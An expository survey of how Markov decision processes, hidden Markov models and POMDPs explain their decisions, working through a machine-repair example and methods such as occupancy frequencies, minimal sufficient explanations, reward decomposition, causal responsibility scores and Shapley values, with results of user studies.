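# How Markov decision processes and hidden Markov models explain their decisions, and where the explanations fail

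## Markov models and what counts as explaining their decisions

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, not on the path that led there. This assumption is called the Markov property, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov (1856–1922). The simplest version, the Markov chain, has only states and probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and rewards, and is used to choose actions over time. It came out of operations research in the 1950s. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the states can be observed only indirectly, through noisy observations. Leonard Baum and others described HMMs in the 1960s, and speech researchers took them up in the 1970s. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines the actions and rewards of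 an MDP with the hidden states of an HMM.

Markov models appeal to people who want explanations from machines because their parts can be read directly. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that an MDP usually holds the key variables of its decisions explicitly. A neural network trained to pick actions may behave the same way but contain no table of rewards or probabilities to look up. The readable parts of a Markov model aren't an explanation by themselves, though, and most of the work is in turning them into one.

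### Choosing actions

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The agent, which chooses the actions, always knows the current state and is uncertain only about what its actions will lead to.

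Whether a real system has the Markov property depends a good deal on how the modeller defines the states. If a machine wears out faster after its fourth repair than after its first, "in good condition" is not a Markov state, because the machine's future also depends on how many times it has been repaired. Adding the repair count to the state restores the property but makes the model bigger.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Comparing policies requires a single score for a stream of future rewards. The usual score is the discounted sum, in which a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this equals the expected total reward if the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. With γ = 0.9, such a process would last ten steps on average.

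The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of wherever the system goes next. There is one such linear equation per state, and together they have exactly one solution.

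The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the policy's action. Explaining an MDP's decision therefore amounts to explaining why the chosen action has the highest expected utility, as *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) puts it.

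### A machine that wears out

A small example makes this concrete. A factory has one machine, which is Good, Worn or Broken, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good (0.8) or Worn (0.2) |
| Worn | Run | 10 | Worn (0.5) or Broken (0.5) |
| Good or Worn | Repair | −5 | Good |
| Broken | Replace | −40 | Good |

Take the policy that runs a good machine and repairs a worn one. (A broken machine leaves no choice.) The Bellman equation becomes three equations:

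V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn)]

V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(Good)

V(Broken) = −40 + 0.9 V(Good)

Substituting the expression for V(Worn) into the top line gives V(Good) = 9.1 + 0.882 V(Good), so V(Good) = 9.1 / 0.118 = 77.12. The other values are then V(Worn) = 64.41 and V(Broken) = 29.41. For comparison, a machine that never wore out would have a value of 100.

The policy is optimal because no single change of action improves it. In Worn, repairing is worth 64.41, while running is worth 10 + 0.9 × [0.5 × 64.41 + 0.5 × 29.41] = 52.22, about 12 less. In Good, running is worth 77.12 and repairing is worth 64.41.

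The figure of 52.22 is the value of running the worn machine once and then going back to the sensible policy. Always running worn machines until they break is worth only 22.32 from the same starting point, because it also lowers the value of every state that follows (a good machine would then be worth 50.06). An operator who asks "why not just run it?" could mean either comparison.

The answer also depends on how many future steps the calculation includes. If the factory closes after the next step, running the worn machine earns 10 and repairing it loses 5, so the best policy is to run it. With two steps left, running is worth −3.5 and repairing is worth 4, so repairing is better. With an endless horizon, the best policy is to run the machine if the discount factor is below about 0.48, because future rewards then count for too little to justify the repair. Part of the reason for repairing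 is therefore the horizon or the discount factor, which nobody can observe by looking at the machine.

### When nobody can see the state

An HMM has no actions or rewards. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, introduce it with a climatologist who has lost the weather records for Baltimore but has found a diary of how many ice creams one man ate each day of a summer. The hidden states are hot and cold days. In their model, the day after a hot day is also hot with probability 0.6, and the man eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. The model assumes that each day's weather depends only on the previous day's weather, and that the number of ice creams he eats each day depends only on that day's weather.

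An HMM's output is a conclusion about what happened. This can be the best sequence of hidden states for all the observations, though methods define "best" differently. It can also be a class. For example, an engineer can fit one HMM to recordings of each word, then classify a new recording as the word whose model gives it the highest probability. Explaining either kind of conclusion means identifying which observations and assumptions led to it rather than another.

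A POMDP adds actions and rewards to a hidden Markov model, and the state stays hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building where some corridors look alike and the robot's sensors are sometimes wrong. If the robot acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Acting on its most probable location is better but not sufficient in general, because this ignores how uncertain the robot is. When it is lost, it may do best to go and read a sign.

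In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a robot can't observe its state directly, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The robot recomputes this belief from its previous belief, its last action and its new observation. The belief state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state, so beliefs have the Markov property. A POMDP policy gives an action for each belief.

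This makes decisions harder to explain. If the operator of the worn machine can only listen to it, they can no longer say "repair, because it is worn". The accurate reason is closer to "repair, because it is probably worn, and inspecting it first isn't worth the delay". Nobody can list the policy line by line either, because it now covers a continuum of possible beliefs about the machine's state instead of just three states.

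### Why a printout of the computation won't do

One way to answer "why repair?" is to show the working, as some early expert systems roughly did. MYCIN, a medical program, offered its execution trace, the record of the rules it had applied. Khan and colleagues judge this approach infeasible for MDPs because the computation is too complex. Their test case, which recommends pairs of elective courses to undergraduates at the University of Waterloo, has 117.4 million states and 21 actions. If every pair were open in every state, one pass over the model would produce about 2.5 billion action values.

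Numbers like that are normal because the state space generally grows exponentially with the number of features, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes. A factored MDP describes its states with named variables (courses passed, current term) instead of listing them one at a time. In the paper's small coffee example, six variables represent 400 states. Guestrin (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, reports experiments on problems with more than 10^40 states. Factoring makes the model much shorter to write down and provides variable names that an explanation can use, but it does not shorten the list of values. HMMs have the same problem. For a 90-day summer of hot and cold days, there are 2^90 possible weather sequences, more than 10^27.

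Even for the small three-state machine, the printout is a poor explanation because its reasoning is circular. Repairing is worth 64.41 because a good machine is worth 77.12, and a good machine is worth 77.12 partly because a worn one is worth 64.41. Every number is correct, but each depends on the others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) treats rewards as an agent's goals but finds that citing them alone doesn't give a meaningful explanation either, because they are merely numbers. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that a complete list of causes, on the other hand, risks overwhelming the person who asked.

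An explanation therefore has to be selective, and Nashed and colleagues describe four steps for producing one. A system must work out what the person is contrasting (why this action and not that one), find the causes of the difference, choose a few of them to pass on, and put those into words or pictures. They call each step a difficult open research question. A printout only provides raw material for finding the causes, so the reader has to do the rest.

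### What a person may be asking for

"Explain this" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one is often useless for the others.

People most often ask about a single action. The work on causal explanation just mentioned cites earlier research which found that "why" and "why not" are the most common questions. For the machine, answering them means comparing 64.41 with 52.22 and explaining where the difference comes from. In a sequential problem, that explanation has to cover more than the features of the current state. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that knowing which inputs influenced a choice doesn't show how the choice serves the long-term objective, or how the agent expects to handle what comes next.

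A plant manager who has to approve the system needs instead to know how the policy behaves in every situation, including those that haven't come up yet. "Run when good, repair when worn" fully describes the policy for the small machine. A policy covering 117.4 million states can't be described that briefly without simplifying it, and the manager then needs to know what the simplification left out. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. It also reports that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to classify this work, so the division used here is one of convenience.

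People may also want to know whether the model is right, for example whether worn machines really are as likely to break as not, or whether a replacement really costs 40. Baier and colleagues count the agent's model of its environment, and any mismatch between that model and reality, as something to explain in its own right. In practice, people raise this question without saying so. When Khan and colleagues showed their course recommendations to 37 computer science students, the students asked for information beyond the explanation in 69% of the responses (77 of 111). Further questioning showed that their complaint was about the model, which ignored a student's interests, career plans and how hard a course was, so a better-worded explanation of the same model would not have helped them.

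### Faithful explanations and good decisions

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision, even if the decision was a bad one. Suppose the factory has found a cheaper supplier and can replace a broken machine for 10, but nobody has updated the model. With the right figure, running the worn machine is worth 65.72 and repairing it 64.41, so the factory should run it. The system still repairs it and explains that a breakdown would cost 40. This explanation is faithful because the system chose the repair using that outdated figure.

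A correct model doesn't remove the gap either. The standard solution method, value iteration, recomputes every state's value from the previous estimates until they stop changing much. Kaelbling and colleagues state that if no value moved by more than ε in the last pass, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when the discount γ is 0.9. Where two actions are nearly tied, the policy may pick the worse one, and a faithful explanation will include the approximate values that made that action look better.

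Researchers differ on whether an explanation must show that the decision was optimal. Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient only if it proves the action optimal in the model, so a suboptimal action cannot have a sufficient explanation. Nashed and colleagues allow for a fixed policy that may be suboptimal and ask which features of the state caused its choice. *STACHE* (2025) goes further. Its algorithm treats the policy as a black box and searches for the connected region of states in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest change to the state that would change the action. The results match the policy's behaviour exactly and can be used to spot brittleness. A small region doesn't prove a fault, because competent policies also had small regions for actions that need precision, such as picking something up. For debugging, explanations that don't require optimality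 seem more useful, because the decisions that most need explaining are often bad ones.

The opposite failure, a plausible but false explanation of a sound decision, is harder to notice. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which covers a planning method that samples possible futures instead of valuing every state, favours explanations grounded in the actual decision process over summaries invented afterwards. In the factory example, "The machine was due for its regular service" sounds reasonable and fits the repair, but the model contains no service schedule. An operator who believed this explanation would expect the next repair on a certain date, but it will come whenever the machine is next worn.

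## Explaining an action by expected events and rewards

Repairing the worn machine has a value of 64.41, which combines everything that might happen to the machine afterwards. An operator can't do much with this number alone. Splitting it into how often the machine is expected to be good, worn or broken, and the reward or penalty for each event, makes it easier to understand.

### Counting visits

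The occupancy frequency of a state, λ, is the expected number of visits to it under a policy, where a visit t steps from now counts as γ^t of a visit. For a policy π that starts in state s₀, each state s′ has one linear equation:

λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) λ(s)

The sum runs over all states s, and δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. So the count for a state is one visit if the system starts there, plus the discounted number of arrivals from elsewhere. The value of the policy is each frequency times the reward in that state:

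V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) R(s, π(s))

For a worn machine, the two options look like this:

| Action now (usual policy afterwards) | Visits to Good | Visits to Worn | Visits to Broken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 7.63 | 2.37 | 0 | 64.41 |
| Run | 6.86 | 2.69 | 0.45 | 52.22 |

Each row adds up to 10 visits, the average length of a process with a discount factor of 0.9. If the factory repairs the machine, the visits to Good contribute 76.27 and the visits to Worn contribute −11.86, for a total of 64.41. The right-hand side of the formula contains no state values, so the explanation avoids the circularity of the Bellman equation. It also gives the operator a reason based on events, since running the machine leads to an expected 0.45 breakdowns and repairing it leads to none.

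Computing these frequencies requires a model of the transitions, which many reinforcement learning agents lack because they learn action values by trial and error. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, expected visits can't be recovered from action values. Their counterexample is a fork where either branch can end in a reward of 2. Both branches have the value 2, so the value is consistent with either outcome. They propose keeping a second table during learning, which records expected visits and is updated by the same rule as the action values. If both tables start at zero, visits times rewards equals the action value after every update, although this guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. In blackjack, the visit table showed that one badly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often it would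 go bust.

### The fewest events that prove the point

An explanation could simply name the good event that the recommended action makes most frequent. Khan and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle the matter, because an inferior action can also have the highest frequency of reaching some well-rewarded situation. Their minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of events that proves the recommended action better than all the others. The method works as follows:

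1. Group the states by the reward they earn, and compute each group's occupancy frequency under the optimal policy.
2. Multiply each frequency by its reward. The result is a term, and all the terms together add up to the action's value.
3. Work out what each term would be if its group earned the lowest possible reward. The difference is the gain from mentioning that group.
4. Sort the terms by gain and add them to the explanation, largest first. Every term still left out counts at its worst-case value.
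5. Stop when the total exceeds the value of every other action.

For the worn machine, the lowest possible reward is −40. If the explanation includes only the visits to Good, the total is 76.3 − 94.9 = −18.6, because the 2.37 visits to Worn count as if each were a breakdown. That is below 52.22, the value of running the machine. Adding the visits to Worn brings the total to 64.41, so two terms complete the explanation.

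Someone who hears only about the good states might object that the rest could be disastrous, so step 4 assumes the worst about the omitted states to guarantee that they can't overturn the recommendation. But this rule also means that the group with the lowest reward always has a gain of zero, so the method never picks it. Neither of the two terms covers breakdowns, even though the repair is done only to avoid one. Khan and colleagues argue that such information is implicit, since the best action will rarely reach a very bad state.

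A designer can make it explicit by splitting the reward into separate variables for production, repairs and replacements. The leading term is then "no replacement", and the explanation needs three terms instead of two, though no reward has changed. The authors prove that adding a constant to the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the explanation the same, but dividing the rewards into different variables can change it.

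The system puts each term into one of three sentence templates. If the recommended action's frequency is at least double the next highest, the sentence ends "which is higher than any other action". If it leads by less, the ending is "as high as any other action". Both templates have matching versions for low frequencies, and the third gives only the count. For the machine, the operator would read that repairing is likely to lead to a good machine about 7.63 times, which is as high as any other action. The sentence doesn't show that repairing leads the alternative, at 6.86. The operator also sees no rewards and no value for the alternative, so can't check the proof.

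### How long the explanations were

The method can handle large models because it needs only one term per value of each reward variable, however many states there are. Khan and colleagues tried it on their course-advising model, which has 117.4 million states, and on a model with 207,360 states that decides when to prompt a person with dementia who is washing their hands. The handwashing explanations are for the caregiver. The last column of the table shows the value of the second-best action divided by the value of the best, so a figure near 1 means the two actions have almost the same value.

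| Model | Terms in the explanation | Starting states | Second-best ÷ best (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course advising (4 terms available) | 1 | 134 | 0.46 |
| | 2 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Handwashing (19 terms available) | 2 | 142 | 0.51 |
| | 3 | 94 | 0.62 |
| | 4 | 119 | 0.68 |
| | 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| | 6 | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations of close decisions generally need more terms, because they have less room for pessimistic assumptions. But length is only a rough guide to closeness. Among the one-term course explanations, the ratio had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so some of them probably covered close decisions.

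With the policy computed beforehand, an explanation took about one second for course advising and four for handwashing on a Pentium IV laptop. The course model was faster despite having over 500 times as many states, because its reward function is simpler. In the worst case, the time needed to compute the frequencies grows with the cube of the number of states. The implementation avoids most of that computation by using decision diagrams, which merge states that have identical values.

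### What the students made of them

Each of the 37 students saw five recommendations, three with computed explanations and two with explanations from human advisors. They understood the computed explanation without further information in 59% of the 111 responses and believed it was accurate in 76%. In 71%, they reported that it gave them extra information that helped them decide. Most of those who wanted more information asked either how the other actions compared or where the transition probabilities came from.

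Students disagreed with the recommendation at first in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. In most of the other 17, they still disagreed because of factors that the model lacked. It is unclear whether the explanation helped in the nine cases, because the study didn't check whether these students ended up with better courses, and an explanation from a model that ignores a student's interests can persuade the student to take the wrong course.

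When the students compared the two kinds of explanation, 65% found the advisors' easier to understand. Asked which was most convincing, 57% chose having both, 32% the advisor's alone, and 11% the computed one alone. The advisors thought the model's probabilities could help them check their own impressions of which courses are hard.

Khan, Poupart and Black give a shorter account of the same work in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, where they concede that their method can't justify the transition probabilities or the rewards because it uses no knowledge from outside the model. In *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Khan (2013) later treated an expert's rejection of an explanation as a sign that the model is deficient. He adjusts the model's parameters until the policy agrees with the expert, which can correct wrong parameter values but can't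 add a missing variable.

### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Reward decomposition shows how one action compares with another, which is what many of the students were asking. Most reward functions are sums of different types of reward. A designer who keeps the types separate gets one action value for each, and these add up to the ordinary action value. Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used the technique for explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

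Subtracting one action's parts from another's gives what they call a reward difference explanation. For repairing the worn machine instead of running it:

| Reward type | Repair | Run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 76.27 | 78.64 | −2.37 |
| Repair cost | −11.86 | −8.43 | −3.44 |
| Replacement cost | 0 | −18.00 | +18.00 |
| Total | 64.41 | 52.22 | +12.19 |

The small mismatch in the second row is due to rounding. Repairing reduces production and increases repair costs, but it saves 18.00 in expected replacement costs.

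With many reward types, the full list can overwhelm the reader. An agent tested on the video game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define their own minimal sufficient explanation. Their method adds up all the disadvantages of the preferred action, then lists its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. For the machine, the disadvantages total 5.81 and the replacement saving alone is 18.00, so one advantage is enough. The method then lists the fewest disadvantages that show why every listed advantage is necessary. Here, the extra repair cost of 3.44 is enough.

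This is shorter than the explanation by Khan's method, and it states the breakdown cost directly. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the older definition stricter because it assumes the worst about everything omitted, whereas theirs uses the agent's actual estimates. The older method proves more, since it covers every alternative at once, while a reward difference covers only one pair of actions.

### Parts that don't belong together

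The parts explain a decision faithfully only if they all describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an existing learning method, the hybrid reward architecture, violates this condition because it learns each part separately and assumes that the agent will then do whatever is best for that part alone.

For the worn machine, that method would value repairing at 76.01, although no policy can earn more than 64.41. It calculates its production figure as if the factory will never repair again, so as not to lose output, but its replacement figure as if the factory will repair every worn machine, and the factory can't do both.

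The corrected method finds the action with the best total at every update, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent takes that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts then converge to their correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, though their network versions came close to the true values in a small grid world. In that world, the agent trained by the faulty method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the split values showed that the agent was delaying because it expected to collect some gold first.

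Splitting values also exposed a problem in agents that performed well. In Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a rocket, designers add shaping rewards, which are small bonuses and penalties that guide learning. The explanations showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance governed almost every decision, even near the landing pad, where the penalty for crashing should have mattered most. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues later extended the approach to actor-critic methods, which learn a policy alongside the value estimates, and used it to diagnose failures in learning. Reward decomposition may be most useful for debugging, because engineers know what each reward type was for.

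### One good reason for a choice that is nearly a tie

Now suppose a worn machine breaks down with probability 0.12 per step instead of 0.5. Repairing is still the best action and still worth 64.41, but running is now worth 64.19.

| Breakdown probability | Production | Repair cost | Replacement cost | Net advantage of repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.37 | −3.44 | +18.00 | +12.19 |
| 0.12 | −2.37 | −1.73 | +4.32 | +0.22 |

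The disadvantages total 4.10 and the replacement saving is 4.32, so the same single reason suffices. An operator would read "repair, because it avoids replacement costs" in both cases, although the advice is robust only in the first. In the second, lowering the breakdown probability from 0.12 to 0.11 would reverse it, and factory breakdown rates are rarely known that precisely.

Adding the critical disadvantage, which is now the lost production, may still mislead the operator. The operator sees 4.32 against 2.37 and may infer a margin of 1.95, almost nine times the real one. Khan's method does no better here, because its two sentences about visits to Good and Worn are identical at both breakdown probabilities.

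The problem is that both definitions count the listed reasons as sufficient if they put one action ahead, even by only 0.22. The simplest fix is to print the net advantage next to the reasons. Another is to show diverse alternatives that are nearly as good as the agent's choice, as *What are my options?* (2025) does.

### When the numbers have no plain meaning

The rewards in the machine example are easy to understand because production and repair costs are amounts of money. A shaping reward for the angle of a rocket means little to anyone but its designer. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that simulates what the agent will do. Instead of quoting rewards, it translates the simulated states and actions into outcomes that a user would recognise, such as ending up in a trap.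 Someone has to choose those outcomes in advance and train classifiers to detect them.

Occupancy frequencies cause a different confusion because they are discounted. One of Khan's handwashing explanations recommends doing nothing for now, partly because this is likely to lead to "no prompt" about 12.71 times. The model runs for 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so even a state visited at every step would have a frequency of only 19.88. A caregiver who reads 12.71 as an ordinary count will think that prompt-free steps are rare, when they make up nearly two thirds of the discounted total. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that users may need to be told about the discount factor. Explaining it as a 5% chance of ending at each step is unnatural if the designer added it only to make the computation converge.

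Splitting by type also leaves out when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time step instead. For the original machine, repairing yields 15.00 less than running in the first step, 29.25 more in the second and 2.43 less in the third, with little difference after that. An operator who doubts that the repair is worthwhile might find this more useful than the split by type, because it shows that almost all the benefit comes one step after the repair.

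*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines both splits and automates the preparation. One language model reads the reward function's code, identifies its meaningful components and rewrites the code to return them separately, and another checks the result. In tests on a system of four connected water tanks, the best version matched 96.7% of users' questions to the right explanation tool. That figure doesn't show whether the language model identified the right reward components.

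### Comparing whole policies

Users may care less about the next action than about the tradeoffs the agent makes overall. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a complete policy by contrasting it with policies that trade off the same objectives differently. In their example, a robot crosses a building, and its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

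For each objective in turn, the method looks for a policy that does better on it and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. It does this by solving an optimisation problem whose unknowns are occupancy frequencies, because one set of frequencies gives the value of every objective. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also relies on this property, for long-run averages. The robot might then explain that another route would be five minutes shorter, but that it rejected this route because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If no policy does better on an objective, the explanation states that the objective's value is already the best possible.

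Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so Sukkerd and colleagues report counts instead of a score, such as "non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two." They also found that the alternative route must differ enough to be informative. If the method requires only the smallest possible improvement, it may return a route with almost the same consequences. The
 improvement to require depends on the domain, and they leave that choice open.

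In their experiment, 99 people judged whether the robot's route was the best one for a given set of priorities, expressed as dollar costs. Everyone saw the route and its expected consequences, and half also saw the contrasts with alternatives. The contrasts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Their regression implies that a typical participant's chance of answering correctly rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched the person's, and from about 44% to 75% when they didn't. The gain was larger for spotting a robot with the wrong priorities, which is the more important case. But the participants had exact prices to apply, and people with vaguer preferences may find the same contrasts harder to use.

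A person who rejects the robot's priorities will want to know what different ones would lead to. In football, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits each action value into expected amounts of tactically meaningful features and a weight for each, so an analyst can change the weights afterwards and see how the ranking of actions changes. However, even with new weights, the expected amounts still describe how the players behaved in the recorded matches.

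Reweighting the parts does not account for changes in the factory's later decisions. With the cheaper supplier, who replaces the machine for 10, reweighting gives the 65.72 quoted earlier for running it when worn. That figure assumes that the factory will repair the machine every time it is worn after that. If the factory makes a new plan and stops repairing altogether, running is worth 68.93.

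## Explaining an action by its causes and by shares of credit

Causal methods change part of the model or the state and check whether the action changes. If the price in the model were the cheaper supplier's 10 instead of the old 40, the factory would run its worn machine rather than repair it. In that sense, the old price is a cause of the repair. Splitting an action's value into events and rewards doesn't test for causes, because it leaves the model unchanged. A related group of methods uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an action among the features of the state.

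### A causal model of the planner's calculation

A structural causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, so a modeller can change one variable and work out the effects. Some variables form the context, which stays fixed and can never count as a cause. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a house fire, which needs oxygen. Nobody wants oxygen as the explanation for the fire, so a modeller would put it in the context.

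Madumal and colleagues had earlier applied such models to learning agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their action influence model describes how each action affects the environment's variables, using equations learned by regression during training. Nashed and colleagues object that the method requires someone to supply the causal graph in advance and assumes discrete actions and sink states.

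Their own causal model describes the planner's calculation instead of the environment. It uses the equations of value iteration, in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of states, and these values determine the action. A second, simpler model keeps the policy fixed and describes only how the features of the current state determine the action. Together, the two models allow four kinds of cause: state features, rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states.

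Nashed and colleagues put the discount factor in the context because they think people are unlikely to regard it as a cause. This rules out a correct answer for the worn machine, since a low enough discount factor would reverse the decision.

The circularity of the Bellman equation is a problem here too, because the causal analysis needs a graph without loops. If the horizon is finite, the method makes a separate copy of each state for each time step, which removes the loops and keeps the analysis exact. If the horizon is infinite, the method stops after a chosen number of steps and deletes the remaining loops, so the result is approximate.

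### How MeanRESP finds and scores causes

The simplest test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether the action changes, but this can miss causes. Suppose a repair might have cost 15 instead of 5, and a replacement 25 instead of 40. Changing either price alone leaves repairing as the best action, which would suggest that neither price matters. But changing both makes running better than repairing, by 42.11 to 40.68.

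Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, therefore lets other variables change as well:

1. Choose a variable, or a set of variables, to test.
2. Choose some of the other variables, called the contingency, and give them alternative values. Continue only if the action stays the same, both with all of these changes and with any subset of them.
3. Keep these changes and also change the tested variables. Record the share of their alternative values that changes the action.
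4. Average the results and divide by one plus the number of variables in the contingency.

A tested set is a cause if its score is above zero. In the example, each price needs a contingency of one variable, so its basic responsibility is 1/2. A price that could reverse the decision on its own would have a responsibility of 1. MeanRESP's scores are usually lower than basic responsibility because it averages over all the alternative values.

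The average depends heavily on which alternatives the designer allows. If nothing else changes, running the worn machine becomes the better choice once a replacement costs less than 12.91. With alternative prices spread evenly from 0 to 100, the replacement cost scores 0.13. The score is 0.32 if the range is 0 to 40, and zero if it is 30 to 50.

Nashed and colleagues demonstrate the method with a robot that can move left or right towards four goals. Moving left leads to goal 1 (reward 80) with probability 0.4 and goal 2 (−50) with probability 0.6. Moving right nearly always leads to goal 3 (−40), with a 1% chance of goal 4 (100). The robot moves left, and the explanation depends on which part of the model the designer examines:

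| Part of the model | Causes of moving left (score) |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Goal 3 (0.55), goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | Where moving right leads (0.66), where moving left leads (0.56) |
| Future values | Paths to goal 1 contribute most |

If we ignore discounting and the small penalty for each step, moving left is worth 2 and moving right is worth −38.6. Rewards can range from −100 to 100. Even a reward of −100 at goal 2 would only lower the value of moving left to −28, still above −38.6, so goal 2's reward isn't a cause. The last row comes from a separate heuristic, which ranks future states by how much they contribute to the current value. It picks out goal 1 even though the robot is more likely to end up at goal 2.

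In another version, the robot receives a reward of 2 for each repair instead of a penalty of 1. Goal 1 is then no longer listed as a cause, because the robot plans to stay at the service point and repair itself repeatedly. Nashed and colleagues present this as a way to spot a badly specified objective. But the only cause listed is the reward at goal 3, so a designer would have to notice that goal 1 is missing.

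The exact algorithm tries every combination of values, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version samples combinations at random. It never returns a false cause, but it can miss a real one. If a cause's true score is ρ, the chance of missing it after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)^n. For a score of 0.3, this bound is under 3% after ten samples, but for a score of 0.01 it is still about 37% after a hundred.

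Estimating the score accurately takes longer. With k other variables and n samples, the chance that the estimate of a score ρ is wrong by √(ερ) or more is at most 2e^(−εn/3k), for any positive ε. With seven other variables, this formula requires about 2,300 samples to be 95% sure of estimating a score of 0.3 to within 0.1. In tests on Lunar Lander, the scores settled quickly, but their order, which matters when an explanation lists only the top few causes, took longer because many scores were nearly equal.

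### Which explanations people preferred

In the first of two user studies, 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal framework, one for each kind of cause. The other three came from older methods based on state features (Elizalde and colleagues), rewards (Khan and colleagues) and transition probabilities (Wang and colleagues).

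For each of these three kinds of information, people preferred the causal version. The overall order was:

1. Causal explanations using state features or future values (tied)
2. Elizalde's method
3. Causal explanations using rewards or transition probabilities (tied)
4. Khan's method
5. Wang's method

Nashed and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for this order and call the preference for causal explanations overwhelming. But an older method based on state features beat two of the causal ones, so the kind of information also mattered a good deal. The study also put every explanation into the same template, "The car did this because...", which removed the frequencies and comparisons from Khan's sentences. In the paper's example, the causal explanation was also more complete. The older method gave the car's position in the left lane as the reason for moving right. The causal version added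 that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

The second study had 199 participants and used only causal explanations. One group played passengers with no control, and the other played drivers who could take over. Each person saw eight clips, each with one explanation, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, increased their understanding and was necessary. The two groups rated explanations based on future values differently (p = 0.005), but their ratings of the other kinds did not differ significantly. Ratings of trust and understanding were correlated (r = 0.68).

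The drivers also said whether they would take control after seeing each kind of explanation. They were least likely to say they would after explanations based on state features, and generally most likely after those based on rewards. The study didn't establish when drivers should have taken over, so it is unclear which response was better. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation wasn't very realistic.

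### Shares of credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose the players join one at a time. Each player's contribution is the change in the result when they join, and their Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. For a set of players F and a function v that gives the result for any subset C, player i's share is:

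φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every subset C that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of players in it.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties can pass a law, and no party can pass one alone. Each party's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, so the smallest party has as much power as the others.

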